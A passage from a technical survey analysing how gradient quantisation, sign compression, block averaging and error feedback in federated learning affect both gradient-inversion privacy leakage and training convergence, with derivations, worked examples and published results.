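**Half precision.** The float16 format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so it changes an entry by at most 0.05%, except for entries below about 0.00006, which lose more precision. The bfloat16 format covers the same range as a 32-bit float but keeps only 8 significant digits, so its error can reach 0.4%. In both formats the error is proportional to the entry, so most small entries are kept about as accurately as large ones.

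**8-bit integers.** Integer formats space their levels evenly. Jayaraman and Delhibabu (2026), in *TeleZK-FL*, a system for training diagnostic models on patients' data, use the rule

$$q = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{S}\right), -128, 127\right),$$

where $S$ is the step between levels and the clamp cuts off anything outside the range. The receiver multiplies $q$ by $S$ to decode it. The table sets $S$ to the largest entry divided by 127. The choice of $S$ matters a great deal, because every entry smaller than $S/2$ becomes zero.

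The same rule works with any number of evenly spaced levels. With five levels, the smallest entry in the example becomes zero, and the last two entries become equal.

**Random rounding.** Rounding to the nearest level makes the same error every time: an entry of −0.05 would vanish in every round of training. Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*, avoid this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For a gradient $v$ and $s$ levels above zero,

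$$Q_s(v_i) = \lVert v\rVert_2 \,\mathrm{sgn}(v_i)\,\xi_i.$$

To find $\xi_i$, take the whole number $\ell$ for which $|v_i|/\lVert v\rVert_2$ lies between $\ell/s$ and $(\ell+1)/s$. Then

$$\xi_i = \begin{cases} (\ell+1)/s & \text{with probability } s|v_i|/\lVert v\rVert_2 - \ell, \\ \ell/s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The example vector has length 0.579, so with $s = 2$ the levels are 0, ±0.289 and ±0.579. The entry −0.45 becomes −0.579 with probability 0.555 and −0.289 otherwise, which averages to −0.45. In experiments, Alistarh and colleagues cut the gradient into buckets of typically 512 consecutive entries and scaled each bucket by its largest entry instead of its length.

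**Ternary values.** Wen, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *TernGrad*, keep only three levels. An entry $g_k$ becomes

$$\tilde g_k = s\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_k)\,b_k, \qquad P(b_k = 1) = \frac{|g_k|}{s}, \qquad s = \max_j |g_j|,$$

and $b_k$ is otherwise zero. The largest entry always survives, and an entry a ninth of its size survives one time in nine. Wen and colleagues use a separate scale for each layer and first clip any entry more than 2.5 standard deviations from zero. Without the clipping, one extreme entry would inflate $s$ and turn most of the others into zeros.

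In *signSGD* (2018), each client sends only the sign of each gradient entry, which takes one bit. For each entry, the server takes a majority vote among the clients and returns only the winning sign. The vote hides each client's signs from the other clients, but the server still sees them all.

### The interval around each entry

An attacker who knows the quantiser can work out the range that contained each original entry. With the five even levels, which are 0.225 apart, a received −0.225 means the true entry was between −0.3375 and −0.1125, and a received 0 means it was within 0.1125 of zero. Every entry of the true image's gradient must fall within its range, so the attacker can reject any trial image whose gradient has an entry outside its range.

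Random rounding makes the intervals twice as wide. With QSGD at $s = 2$, a received −0.289 could come from anything between −0.579 and 0. But the attacker knows the rounding probabilities, so values near −0.289 are more plausible than values near either end. The errors are also independent across entries, so an attacker can average them out wherever several entries carry the same information.

The scale does not need to be rounded, so if it equals the largest entry of a bucket, the attacker knows that entry exactly. Smaller buckets reveal more such entries, and if each bucket holds only one entry, nothing is quantised.

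### Rounding in a fully connected layer

With a single input, each row of a fully connected layer's weight gradient contains the same pixels, multiplied by the $\delta_i$ of the neuron for that row. Suppose that the client rounds the weight gradients and sends the bias gradients exactly. This is realistic because Alistarh and colleagues did not quantise gradient matrices with fewer than 10,000 entries, and few bias vectors are that large. The results below follow from the layer's algebra, not from experiments.

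Half precision barely affects the division that recovers pixels in the undefended case. Even if the client also rounds the bias gradients, each recovered pixel is off by at most about 0.1% with float16 and 0.8% with bfloat16.

With evenly spaced levels, the outcome depends on whether the neurons share a scale. If they share a step $\Delta$, the entry for pixel $x_j$ moves up from level $m$ to level $m+1$ when

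$$x_j = \frac{(m + \tfrac12)\,\Delta}{|\delta_i|}.$$

Neurons with different $\delta_i$ therefore cut the same pixel at different brightnesses. In the four-pixel example, $\delta$ is −0.5 for neuron 1 and 0.2 for neuron 2, and the largest entry in the layer is 0.45. Five shared levels give $\Delta = 0.225$. Neuron 1 then cuts at 0.225 and 0.675, and neuron 2 cuts at 0.563:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
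|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| From neuron 1 | above 0.675 | below 0.225 | 0.225 to 0.675 | 0.225 to 0.675 |
| From neuron 2 | above 0.563 | below 0.563 | below 0.563 | above 0.563 |
| From both | above 0.675 | below 0.225 | 0.225 to 0.563 | 0.563 to 0.675 |

Neuron 1 alone cannot separate pixels 3 and 4, but the two neurons together can. The scale also reveals pixel 1. Only one entry in the layer rounds to the top level, so that entry must be the 0.45, and pixel 1 is $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$. Taking the midpoints of the other pixels' intervals gives $(0.90, 0.11, 0.39, 0.62)$, which is within 0.02 of the true image at every pixel. More neurons would add more cuts, but none could fall below a quarter of the brightest pixel's value, because anything darker than that rounds to zero in every row.

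If each neuron has its own scale, the cuts fall at the same pixel values for every neuron. The largest entry in row $i$ has magnitude $|\delta_i|$ times the brightest pixel, so dividing by that magnitude cancels $|\delta_i|$, and every row contains the same levels up to sign. In the example, both neurons give $(0.9, 0, 0.45, 0.45)$, and a thousand more would give the same values. With five levels, separate scales are therefore safer. At 8 bits the choice of scale makes little difference, because one row is enough to distinguish 128 grey levels. If the brightest pixel is 1, no recovered pixel is off by more than 0.004, and the copy would typically have a PSNR of about 53 dB.

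Random rounding undoes the protection that separate scales provide. With ternary values and one scale for each neuron, the entry for pixel $j$ stays nonzero in a row with probability $x_j/x_{\max}$. The attacker can therefore estimate the pixel's relative brightness from the share of rows in which its entry is nonzero, with a standard error of at most 0.016 for 1,000 active neurons. Ternary gradients, at 1.6 bits per entry, can thus reveal a nearly continuous range of greys, while deterministic rounding at 2.3 bits reveals only three. The errors still average out with the single scale for each layer that Wen and colleagues use, but the attacker needs more rows for the same accuracy, because rows with a small $\delta_i$ keep few nonzero entries.

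### When the client sends only signs

Pixel values usually start out between 0 and 1. For a single input, $\delta_i x_j$ then has the same sign as $\delta_i$ for every pixel above zero. The signs in each row of the first layer's gradient are therefore all positive or all negative, and they reveal almost nothing about the picture.

Derivation also reveals several gaps in this protection. Alistarh and colleagues define the sign of zero as positive, so a neuron with a negative $\delta_i$ produces a minus for every lit pixel and a plus for every black one. For a handwritten digit on a black background, these signs reveal the digit's outline. Another gap arises because many image pipelines subtract the average brightness before training, so pixels can be negative. The signs then show which pixels are brighter than average, which gives the server a two-tone version of the picture.

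A batch of two can leak more about the inputs than a single image does. If $\delta_i^{(1)}$ is positive and $\delta_i^{(2)}$ is negative, the sign of the mixed entry is positive exactly when

$$\frac{x_j^{(1)}}{x_j^{(2)}} > \frac{|\delta_i^{(2)}|}{\delta_i^{(1)}}.$$

Each of these neurons compares the two images at a different threshold. An attacker who knows or can estimate the $\delta$ values could narrow down the ratio between the images at every pixel, though not the images themselves.

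The scale can leak more than the signs. Alistarh and colleagues describe an older method, 1BitSGD, that sends the signs and an average size for the entries. Wen and colleagues note that it needs one such average for each column of a weight matrix. If a column holds all the weights attached to one input pixel, its average size is $x_j$ times the mean of $|\delta_i|$, so the column scales form a full-resolution copy of the image, up to overall brightness. If a column instead holds the weights of one neuron, its average size reveals only the mean brightness.

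For a single example, the label also survives, because the attacker reads it from the signs of the last layer's bias gradients.

### Bits sent and bits leaked

An uncompressed CIFAR image takes up 24,576 bits, at 8 bits per value. The 11.7 million signs of a ResNet-18 gradient take up about 476 times as many. For an ImageNet photograph, the ratio is still nearly 10.

This ratio gives only an upper bound on how much the gradient leaks. For a first layer with ten neurons and 784 inputs, the client sends 7,840 signs. If the image has no black pixels, these signs carry at most ten bits of information, one for the sign of each $\delta_i$. A surplus of bits therefore shows only that the size of the message does not rule out a full reconstruction.

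A message can be too small to allow exact recovery of every image. QSGD with $s = 1$ and a single scale for the whole gradient sets nearly every entry to zero. Alistarh and colleagues prove that the expected number of nonzero entries is at most $1 + \sqrt{n}$ for a gradient with $n$ entries, which is about 3,400 for ResNet-18. Encoding each one's position in 24 bits and its sign in one more takes about 86,000 bits in total. That is 3.5 times the size of a CIFAR image but only a fourteenth the size of an ImageNet photograph, so the server could not recover every such photograph exactly. It might still recover a recognisable version, since photographs compress well and a good prior supplies missing detail. This setting also adds so much noise that few clients would want to train with it.

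### Tests against inversion attacks

The belief that 8-bit gradients are safe comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose attack worked against half-precision gradients but failed against 8-bit integers. Using 8-bit integers also ruined the model's accuracy, whereas half-precision float16 lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues do not describe how they scaled and rounded the gradients to integers.

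Those missing details probably explain the result. Alistarh and colleagues found that 8-bit gradients in buckets of 512 matched or nearly matched full precision in all their experiments. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 reached 76.7% accuracy instead of 77.0%. This suggests that a badly chosen scale caused the loss in the earlier test. If the levels had to cover the range from −1 to 1, every entry smaller than 0.004 in magnitude would become zero. Such a quantiser could make both the attack and the training fail, but the result would be weak evidence about 8-bit gradients in general.

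*PRECODE* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2021) nevertheless repeated the accuracy figure and left quantisation out of its comparison of defences because of it. Jayaraman and Delhibabu, by contrast, argue that 8-bit rounding substantially degrades the detail needed for reconstruction, and their 8-bit updates barely reduced diagnostic accuracy. They ran no inversion attack, and they acknowledge that quantisation gives no formal guarantee. With their rounding rule, an attacker could still recover the 53 dB copy derived above from a fully connected first layer, but their networks begin with convolutions, where the outcome is harder to predict.

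Ovi, Dey and colleagues, in *Mixed Quantization Enabled Federated Learning to Tackle Gradient Inversion Attacks*, report the most favourable result. Their clients used 8-bit integers for some layers and 16-bit integers for others, and no attack recovered an image. The PSNR of the rebuilt images was:

| Attack | No defence | Mixed quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-distance attack of Zhu and colleagues | 55.3 dB | 8.2 dB |
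| Cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues | 23.3 dB | 7.9 dB |
| R-GAP, which solves for the input layer by layer | 13.5 dB | 8.6 dB |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1.6 percentage points on three image datasets.

Most of this protection came from secrecy. The clients withheld the range of their gradients and the "mode", meaning the formula that sets the scale for each layer, so the server held integers it could not decode. Ovi and colleagues recovered the image only when they decoded the integers with the correct mode. The recovered image had just slight noise in the background, so the rounding itself hid very little.

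The secret also looks weak. Ovi and colleagues count $m^L$ combinations for $m$ modes and $L$ layers, which would be 243 for three modes and the five layers of their network. An attacker may not need to try them all, because decoding multiplies a layer's integers by one unknown number and may add another. The search could treat these numbers as extra unknowns, at most ten for five layers. It is also unclear how the scheme can keep ranges secret and still train properly, since the server averages integers from clients with different ranges and no single scale decodes such an average correctly.

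*Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025) has a similar gap. It reports low SSIM for a random quantiser designed to provide a privacy guarantee, but its attack did not account for the rounding. The attack tried to reconstruct one handwritten digit at a time by matching the trial gradient directly to the quantised update.

Fewer bits do make existing attacks less accurate. When Gong and colleagues ran their active-server attack on ImageNet batches of 32, image quality rose with the number of bits. The most detailed recent figures come from Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, TRACE, targets simulated household robots that learn to navigate and send a gradient after every step. A trained network converts the sequence of gradients into the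 robot's camera images and its actions, of which there are five. Bhujel and colleagues tested robots trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Precision | SSIM, PPO | Actions recovered, PPO | SSIM, A2C | Actions recovered, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.63 | 99.9% | 0.53 | 99.1% |
| 8 bits | 0.62 | 99.9% | 0.53 | 98.3% |
| 4 bits | 0.42 | 37.9% | 0.43 | 50.2% |
| 2 bits | 0.38 | 19.4% | 0.40 | 41.4% |

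Storing each gradient entry in 8 bits gave essentially no protection. At 2 bits, action recovery fell to the level of random guessing under PPO but remained at twice that level under A2C. Bhujel and colleagues did not measure whether robots could still learn to navigate from such coarse gradients.

The attacking network had trained only on unrounded gradients, so the 4-bit and 2-bit results show how well it performed on unfamiliar input, not how much information the rounding removed. Bhujel and colleagues prove that, without an extra training term that rewards varied behaviour, the gradient of the robot's final layer identifies the action exactly. The entries for the chosen action have the opposite sign to those for the other four, so the signs alone would reveal the action, and random rounding never reverses a sign. A simple rule based on the signs could therefore identify the action at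 2 bits, where the trained network did no better than guessing, provided that the final layer's entries did not all round to zero.

Another experiment by Bhujel and colleagues shows how much retraining an attack can improve it. They averaged the robot's gradients over four steps and used the attack to estimate the share of each action. The network trained on single-step gradients had an average error of 0.576, worse than the 0.428 from assuming that all five actions were equally common. A network trained from scratch on averaged gradients cut the error to 0.296. They did not repeat this for quantised gradients, but Yue and colleagues recovered recognisable images from 3-bit gradients, which suggests that an attack built for rounding would also recover more.

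## What coarsening does to convergence and accuracy

Coarsening slows training down if its errors average out, and makes training stop in the wrong place if they don't. If a client coarsened the same gradient many times with an unbiased method, averaging the results would recover the true gradient. Random rounding is unbiased. Block means, block medians and signs are biased, so averaging does not remove their errors. The claims below about block means and medians are derivations unless a source is named, and the accuracy figures come from published experiments.

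### Random rounding adds noise

For a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries and $s$ levels above zero, Alistarh and colleagues prove that their random quantiser QSGD satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Q_s(g) - g\rVert^2 \le \omega\,\lVert g\rVert^2, \qquad \omega = \min\!\left(\frac{d}{s^2}, \frac{\sqrt d}{s}\right).$$

The expected squared length of the message is then at most $1+\omega$ times that of the gradient. For a convex loss, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss grows in proportion to

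$$\max\!\left(\frac{2B}{K\varepsilon^2}, \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $B$ bounds the expected squared length of each client's message, $K$ is the number of clients and $M$ measures how quickly the gradient can change. Quantisation multiplies $B$ by up to $1+\omega$. In most practical cases the first term is the larger one, so the number of rounds also grows by up to $1+\omega$. Adding clients helps, because their rounding errors are independent and partly cancel.

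With $s = \sqrt d$, $\omega$ is 1. Training then takes at most twice as many rounds, and each entry costs about 2.8 bits instead of 32. Fewer levels can be much worse, unless the client cuts the gradient into buckets and gives each bucket its own scale. For the 11.7 million entries of ResNet-18, the bound gives these values of $\omega$:

| Levels above zero | Bits per entry | One scale for the whole gradient | Buckets of 512 entries |
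|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 8 | 27 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 4 | 489 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3,421 | 23 |

These bounds are worst cases. For neuron 1 of the four-pixel example, with $s = 2$, the bound is 1 but the actual value is 0.16.

### A fixed partition stops in the wrong place

Let $P$ be the matrix that replaces each entry with its block mean, and let the server use the same blocks in every round. Write $f$ for the loss, $w$ for the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. Because $P$ is an orthogonal projection, $\langle g, Pg\rangle = \lVert Pg\rVert^2$, and a step along the block means gives

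$$f(w - \eta Pg) \le f(w) - \eta\left(1 - \tfrac{M\eta}{2}\right)\lVert Pg\rVert^2.$$

With exact gradients and a step size below $2/M$, every step therefore lowers the loss until $Pg = 0$. At that point every block mean is zero, but the gradient itself may be large.

Block averaging can stop training before it reaches the minimum. Suppose $f(w) = \tfrac12\lVert w - a\rVert^2$ with $a = (1, -1)$, and both parameters are in one block. At $w = (0, 0)$ the gradient is $(-1, 1)$, whose mean is zero, so the parameters don't move and the loss stays at 1, although the minimum is 0. Starting from $w = (3, 0)$, training lowers the loss but stops at $(1.5, -1.5)$, where the loss is 0.25. Both parameters get the same update, so the difference between them never changes and the final loss depends on the starting point.

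In a whole network, too, all the weights in a block move by the same amount, so the differences between them stay as the random initialisation left them. The clients are in effect training $d/k$ parameters, where $k$ is the block size. More rounds do not remove this limit, and neither do more clients, since the average of their block means is the block mean of their average gradient.

Block averaging discards less of the gradient when neighbouring entries are similar. Wen, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how much is kept in *GWT*, which develops a method to save memory in language-model training. They used the Haar transform, which splits a list of numbers into coarse coefficients and finer details. Each coarse coefficient is the mean of a block of $k$ entries multiplied by $\sqrt k$. In two small language models, the coarse coefficients held 49–52% of the gradient's squared length for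 blocks of four and 36–37% for blocks of eight. Unrelated entries would give 25% and 12.5%. Shuffling the columns of the gradient matrix lowered the share in at least 95% of the samples, so neighbouring entries tend to resemble each other.

*FOAM* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a related paper by some of the same researchers, reports a larger loss. It found that, for blocks of size $k$, the residual was about $1 - 1/k$ times as long as the gradient. That would leave the block means with about 44% of the gradient's squared length for blocks of four and 23% for blocks of eight.

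Wen, Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on the residual:

$$\lVert g - Pg\rVert \le \frac{1}{2\sin(\pi/2k)}\,\lVert \Delta g\rVert,$$

where $\Delta g$ lists the differences between neighbouring entries. In the first layer of an image classifier, with a single input, neighbouring entries of a neuron's gradient are neighbouring pixels times the same factor. Block averaging therefore discards little when the image is smooth. But a smooth image is also one that a low-resolution copy represents well, so training suffers least where the server learns most.

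### Medians and signs can raise the loss

A small step along the block means never raises the loss, but a step along the medians can. For example, a block with gradient entries $(4, -1, -1, -1)$ has mean 0.25 and median $-1$. Subtracting $\eta$ times the median raises all four weights by $\eta$, which raises the loss by about $\eta(4 - 1 - 1 - 1) = \eta$. Using the mean would lower the loss by about $0.25\eta$. The median step raises the loss whenever the median and mean of a block have opposite signs, which is most likely when a few large entries outweigh many small ones.

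With the same four numbers, the majority vote in signSGD can move a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose four clients compute the gradients 4, −1, −1 and −1 for one weight. The average is positive, so the weight should fall, but the vote is three to one for raising it. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) uses these numbers in a counterexample with a single worker that samples one of the four gradients at random. SignSGD raises the expected loss at every step, while ordinary gradient descent lowers it. Bernstein and colleagues, who introduced signSGD in 2018, had proved that it converges on smooth losses, but only under favourable conditions such as Gaussian noise or extremely large batches.

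Those failures come from losing the size of the gradient. Signs can also lose its direction, even when the gradient is exact. In a second counterexample, Karimireddy and colleagues minimise

$$f(x) = \epsilon\,|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1,$$

starting from $(1, 1)$. The signs of the gradient are always $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, so $x_1 + x_2$ stays at 2 and training never reaches the minimum at $(0, 0)$, whatever the step size. A fixed block of two has the opposite defect, because it can change only the sum of its two weights.

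Karimireddy and colleagues extend this to models that depend on each example through a weighted sum of its features. If all the examples have the same pattern of signs, or its reverse, signSGD with one example per step does not reach the optimum. Images whose pixels are all positive meet that condition. For such images, each update adds the same amount to every weight or subtracts it from every weight, so training cannot change the difference between any two pixels' weights.

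The first layer of a deeper network has the same problem, because all the weight gradients of a neuron share one sign. A majority vote among clients with one image each does not help, since each client votes the same way on all of a neuron's weights. The signs reveal almost nothing about the picture in this case, because the server cannot see the differences between pixels, which the layer needs in order to learn.

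### Error feedback and the condition it needs

Error feedback stores the residual on the client and adds it to the next gradient. In round $t$, with stored residual $e_t$, the client computes

$$p_t = \eta g_t + e_t, \qquad \text{sends } C(p_t), \qquad \text{and stores } e_{t+1} = p_t - C(p_t).$$

For this to work, the coarsening $C$ must send at least some fixed fraction of whatever it receives. Karimireddy and colleagues require a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and greater than 0, such that

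$$\lVert C(x) - x\rVert^2 \le (1-\delta)\,\lVert x\rVert^2 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

They then prove, for a single worker and a smooth loss that need not be convex, that after $T$ steps of size $1/\sqrt{T+1}$ the smallest expected squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{4(f_0 - f^*) + M\sigma^2}{2\sqrt{T+1}} + \frac{4M^2\sigma^2(1-\delta)}{\delta^2(T+1)}.$$

Here $f_0$ is the starting loss, $f^*$ the lowest possible loss and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the expected squared length of the gradients. Only the second term depends on $\delta$, and it shrinks faster than the first, so it hardly matters after a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta^2$. Feedback also helps unbiased quantisers by moving the factor $1+\omega$ out of the term that shrinks more slowly.

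The guarantee is weaker for non-smooth convex losses, because $\delta$ then affects the leading term. With $\delta = 1/4$, the bound is 3.9 times as large as without coarsening, and it would take about 15 times as many steps to reach the same bound.

Signs meet the condition if the client also sends a scale. The coarsening $C(p) = (\lVert p\rVert_1/d)\,\mathrm{sgn}(p)$, where $\lVert p\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values, has

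$$\delta = \frac{\lVert p\rVert_1^2}{d\,\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$

This value is $1/d$ if only one entry is nonzero and 1 if all entries have the same size. Karimireddy and colleagues never saw it fall below 0.13 while training a VGG19 image classifier on CIFAR-10.

A fixed partition violates the condition. If every block of $x$ has a mean of zero, then $Px = 0$ and the error is as long as $x$ itself, which forces $\delta$ to be zero. Error feedback then achieves nothing. The stored residual has a mean of zero in every block, so averaging removes it again in the next round:

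$$P(\eta g_t + e_t) = \eta Pg_t + Pe_t = \eta Pg_t.$$

The client sends the same values it would have sent without feedback and never sends the residual. In the two-parameter example, the residual grows by $\eta(-1, 1)$ every round while the weights stay at zero.

### A new random partition every round

The client can avoid this by drawing new blocks each round, independently of the gradient. Two given entries then share a block with probability $(k-1)/(d-1)$. Averaging over all partitions into blocks of $k$ gives, for a vector $x$ with mean $\bar x$,

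$$\mathbb{E}[Px] = \delta x + (1-\delta)\,\bar x\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d-k}{k(d-1)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. It follows that $\mathbb{E}\lVert Px - x\rVert^2 \le (1-\delta)\lVert x\rVert^2$. The theorem allows random coarsenings that meet the condition on average, so error feedback now works. For a large gradient $\delta$ is almost exactly $1/k$. With four entries in blocks of two it is $1/3$. The two-parameter example remains stuck, because two entries can form only one block of two.

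The factor $(1-\delta)/\delta^2$ in the convergence bound is about 12 for blocks of four and 9,900 for blocks of 100. Training with large blocks may therefore take very long to catch up with ordinary training. Random partitions also allow some progress without error feedback, because the expected step contains the true gradient shrunk to about $1/k$ of its length. With exact gradients and the same step size, the guaranteed progress per round is about $k$ times smaller.

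Random partitions do not fix the problem with medians. If only one entry of a gradient is nonzero, every block of three or more entries has a median of zero under any partition. The client then sends only zeros, so $\delta$ is zero. Real gradients are rarely that sparse, but those of layers with many inactive ReLU neurons come close.

### What the server gains from error feedback

Error feedback repairs training by sending the withheld part later. Adding up the client's messages over $T$ rounds gives

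$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(p_t) = \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t - e_T.$$

All the intermediate residuals cancel, so the server can recover the sum of the true gradients to within the last residual. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the residual's expected squared length stays below $4(1-\delta)\eta^2\sigma^2/\delta^2$ however long training runs. The error in the average gradient therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

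Suppose neuron 1 of the four-pixel example produces the same gradient, $(-0.45, -0.05, -0.20, -0.30)$, in every round, and the client sends scaled signs with $\eta = 1$. The first message is $-0.25$ for every weight. Dividing it by the bias gradient of $-0.5$ gives a flat grey of 0.5. The client stores the residual $(-0.20, 0.20, 0.05, -0.05)$, and in the second round it coarsens $(-0.65, 0.15, -0.15, -0.35)$. The second sign is now positive, which reveals that pixel 2 is the darkest. After ten rounds, the average message divided by the bias gradient is $(0.77, 0.07, 0.33, 0.63)$, compared with a true image of $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6)$. Without feedback, the server would still have a flat grey.

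Fresh partitions leak even without feedback. Four pixels can form two blocks of two in three ways. If the client happens to use a different one in each of three rounds, the server learns the mean of every pair of pixels:

| Blocks | Means recovered |
|---|---|
| Pixels 1 and 2; pixels 3 and 4 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Pixels 1 and 3; pixels 2 and 4 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| Pixels 1 and 4; pixels 2 and 3 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

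These means determine the whole image, even if the model changes between rounds, because the server divides each message by that round's bias gradient. A fixed partition would have revealed only the first row, but it would also have kept the model from learning the differences within each block.

Both examples assume that the client reuses the same image. When the batch changes, the sum mixes gradients from different images. Old residuals also act as noise in each message, which may hinder an attacker who looks at only one round. A client that takes part only once never sends its residual.

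Researchers have noticed this drawback but have hardly measured it. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) warns that feedback on the client may increase leakage when the signs carry a differential privacy guarantee, but leaves calculating the increase to future work. Its algorithm applies feedback only on the server, which adds no leakage but recovers only what the server discards when it compresses the clients' combined signs. In its experiments, the variants with feedback did not always train better, possibly because feedback carried wrong votes into later rounds.

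In *Revisiting Gradient Pruning*, Xue, Hu and colleagues use error feedback on the client as part of a defence against gradient inversion. In one setting, the client drops the largest 5% and the smallest 75% of the entries and adds them to the next gradient. They argue that a defence should make the distance between the true gradient and the sent one as large as accuracy allows. That distance, relative to the gradient's length, is at most $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Following this advice means choosing a small $\delta$, but the convergence penalty from error feedback grows as $1/\delta^2$.

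The security theorem covers the distortion of a single gradient but not the dropped entries that error feedback sends in later rounds. Small entries accumulate until the client sends them. An entry dropped for being too large will often be too large again in the next round, so it may never reach the server. That would protect the largest entries, but it would also stop updates to the weights that most need to change. The convergence analysis excludes this case by assuming that pruning keeps some fraction of every gradient's norm, which is false when the dropped large entries account for the entire norm.

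### Measured accuracy

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, on a single machine. Every version used a separately tuned learning rate. The table gives the test accuracy of each version. Ordinary training here used momentum, a running average of past gradients:

| Batch size | Ordinary training | Scaled signs with error feedback | Scaled signs | Signs with momentum |
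|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75.4% | 74.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 72.7% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 74.3% | 38.6% | 68.3% |

Scaling alone was adequate for large batches but failed for small ones. This matters for privacy because small batches are the easiest to invert. A client with little data per step would need error feedback to train even moderately well on gradient signs, and would then leak more information over time.

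Coarsening gradients can raise test loss even when training loss is low. In a simulated regression problem with more parameters than examples, Karimireddy and colleagues found that signSGD fitted the training data perfectly while its test loss stayed above 0.8. With error feedback, the test loss also fell to zero.

The closest test of block means is an experiment in *FOAM*. The FOAM optimiser stores the running averages used by Adam, a standard training algorithm, as block means, and adds the current residual back before each update. Wen, Wang and colleagues also trained two small language models without the residual, so that all the weights in a block received identical updates. Training was significantly slower and produced worse models. *FOAM* reports these results only as curves, without numerical values. The experiment averaged only the attention and feed-forward layers, which hold less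 than half of the smaller model's parameters, so a defence that averaged every layer could do worse.

The main results for FOAM and GWT are of little use for judging block averaging as a defence, although both papers report lower error than Adam. Both methods save memory on a machine that already has the full gradient, and both use all of it in every update. GWT trains on the high-frequency coefficients, or details, as well as the low-frequency ones, whereas a client using block averaging withholds the details. Wen, Luo and colleagues found that the details supplied 94–97% of the agreement between GWT's update and the current gradient. That figure probably exaggerates their importance, because GWT smooths the block means over many steps and applies the details directly. Still, block size had little effect on the final error, and the researchers suggest that the details may matter more than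 the block means.

A comparison in *FOAM* gives a better idea of the cost of discarding part of the gradient. GaLore projects each gradient matrix onto a few directions, which it recomputes from time to time, and discards the rest. LDAdamW also projects, but it keeps changing the directions and uses error feedback. Wen, Wang and colleagues trained language models of four sizes with each method and measured perplexity, a score of prediction error for which lower is better:

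| Method | 60M parameters | 130M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, full gradient | 29.57 | 22.86 | 17.33 | 14.51 |
| GaLore, a quarter of the directions | 34.38 | 26.47 | 19.36 | 15.66 |
| GaLore, an eighth of the directions | 39.94 | 30.02 | 21.59 | 17.52 |
| LDAdamW | 29.27 | 22.86 | 17.53 | 14.88 |

LDAdamW used as much memory as GaLore with a quarter of the directions and removed most or all of the loss. The two methods differ in other ways, so feedback may not account for all of the improvement, but the result is consistent with the theory. Fixed blocks would probably do worse than GaLore at the same degree of compression, because GaLore chooses its directions to fit the gradient and fixed blocks ignore it.

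### The disagreement over 8-bit gradients

Zhu and colleagues lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy with 8-bit integers, which looks even stranger beside the results for signs. On the same dataset, CIFAR-100, scaled signs with error feedback lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point at one bit per entry, and scaled signs without feedback lowered it by about two at a batch size of 128. The networks differed, but the 8-bit loss can hardly be due to having too few bits if one bit is nearly enough.

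The likely cause is a badly chosen scale, which does lasting damage when the rounding is deterministic. If the levels run from −1 to 1, a weight whose gradient always stays below about 0.004 in magnitude is never updated, just as the differences between weights in a fixed block never change.

The noise tests by Zhu and colleagues support this explanation. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001, or a typical size of about 0.03, reduced accuracy only from 76.3% to 73.3%. If the 8-bit rounding covered the range from −1 to 1, it changed no entry in that range by more than 0.004. The rounding error would then have been several times smaller than the noise but far more damaging, which makes sense if the noise averaged out over many steps and the rounding error did not. This comparison also assumes that the reported noise levels are variances, not standard deviations.

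Random rounding, separate scales for small buckets, and error feedback each address part of the problem, and Alistarh and colleagues needed only the first two to train with 8-bit gradients almost without loss of accuracy. The 22.6-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy 8-bit gradients lose. But a quantiser with suitable scales also sends the server many of the small entries that the cruder one erased.

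## Attacks adapted to coarsened gradients

An attacker who knows how the client coarsens its gradient can coarsen every trial gradient in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, write such an attack as a single search problem. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(C(g'),\, C(g)\big) + \lambda R(x'),$$

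where $g'$ is the gradient of the trial image $x'$, $C(g)$ is the message from the client, $D$ is a distance and $R$ is a prior that penalises implausible images. If $C$ has no useful derivative, the attacker replaces it with a smooth substitute during the search. The prior has to supply whatever $C$ removed.

The attacker rarely has to guess the coarsening rule $C$. A server that decodes the messages usually knows it. An attacker can also usually infer it from the messages, because block averaging leaves groups of identical numbers and a quantiser leaves a few evenly spaced values. Li and colleagues similarly estimate a client's pruning rate from the share of entries that are zero.

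The formulas for block means and rounding below are derivations, as are all results for the four-pixel example. The scores come from published experiments.

### Block means

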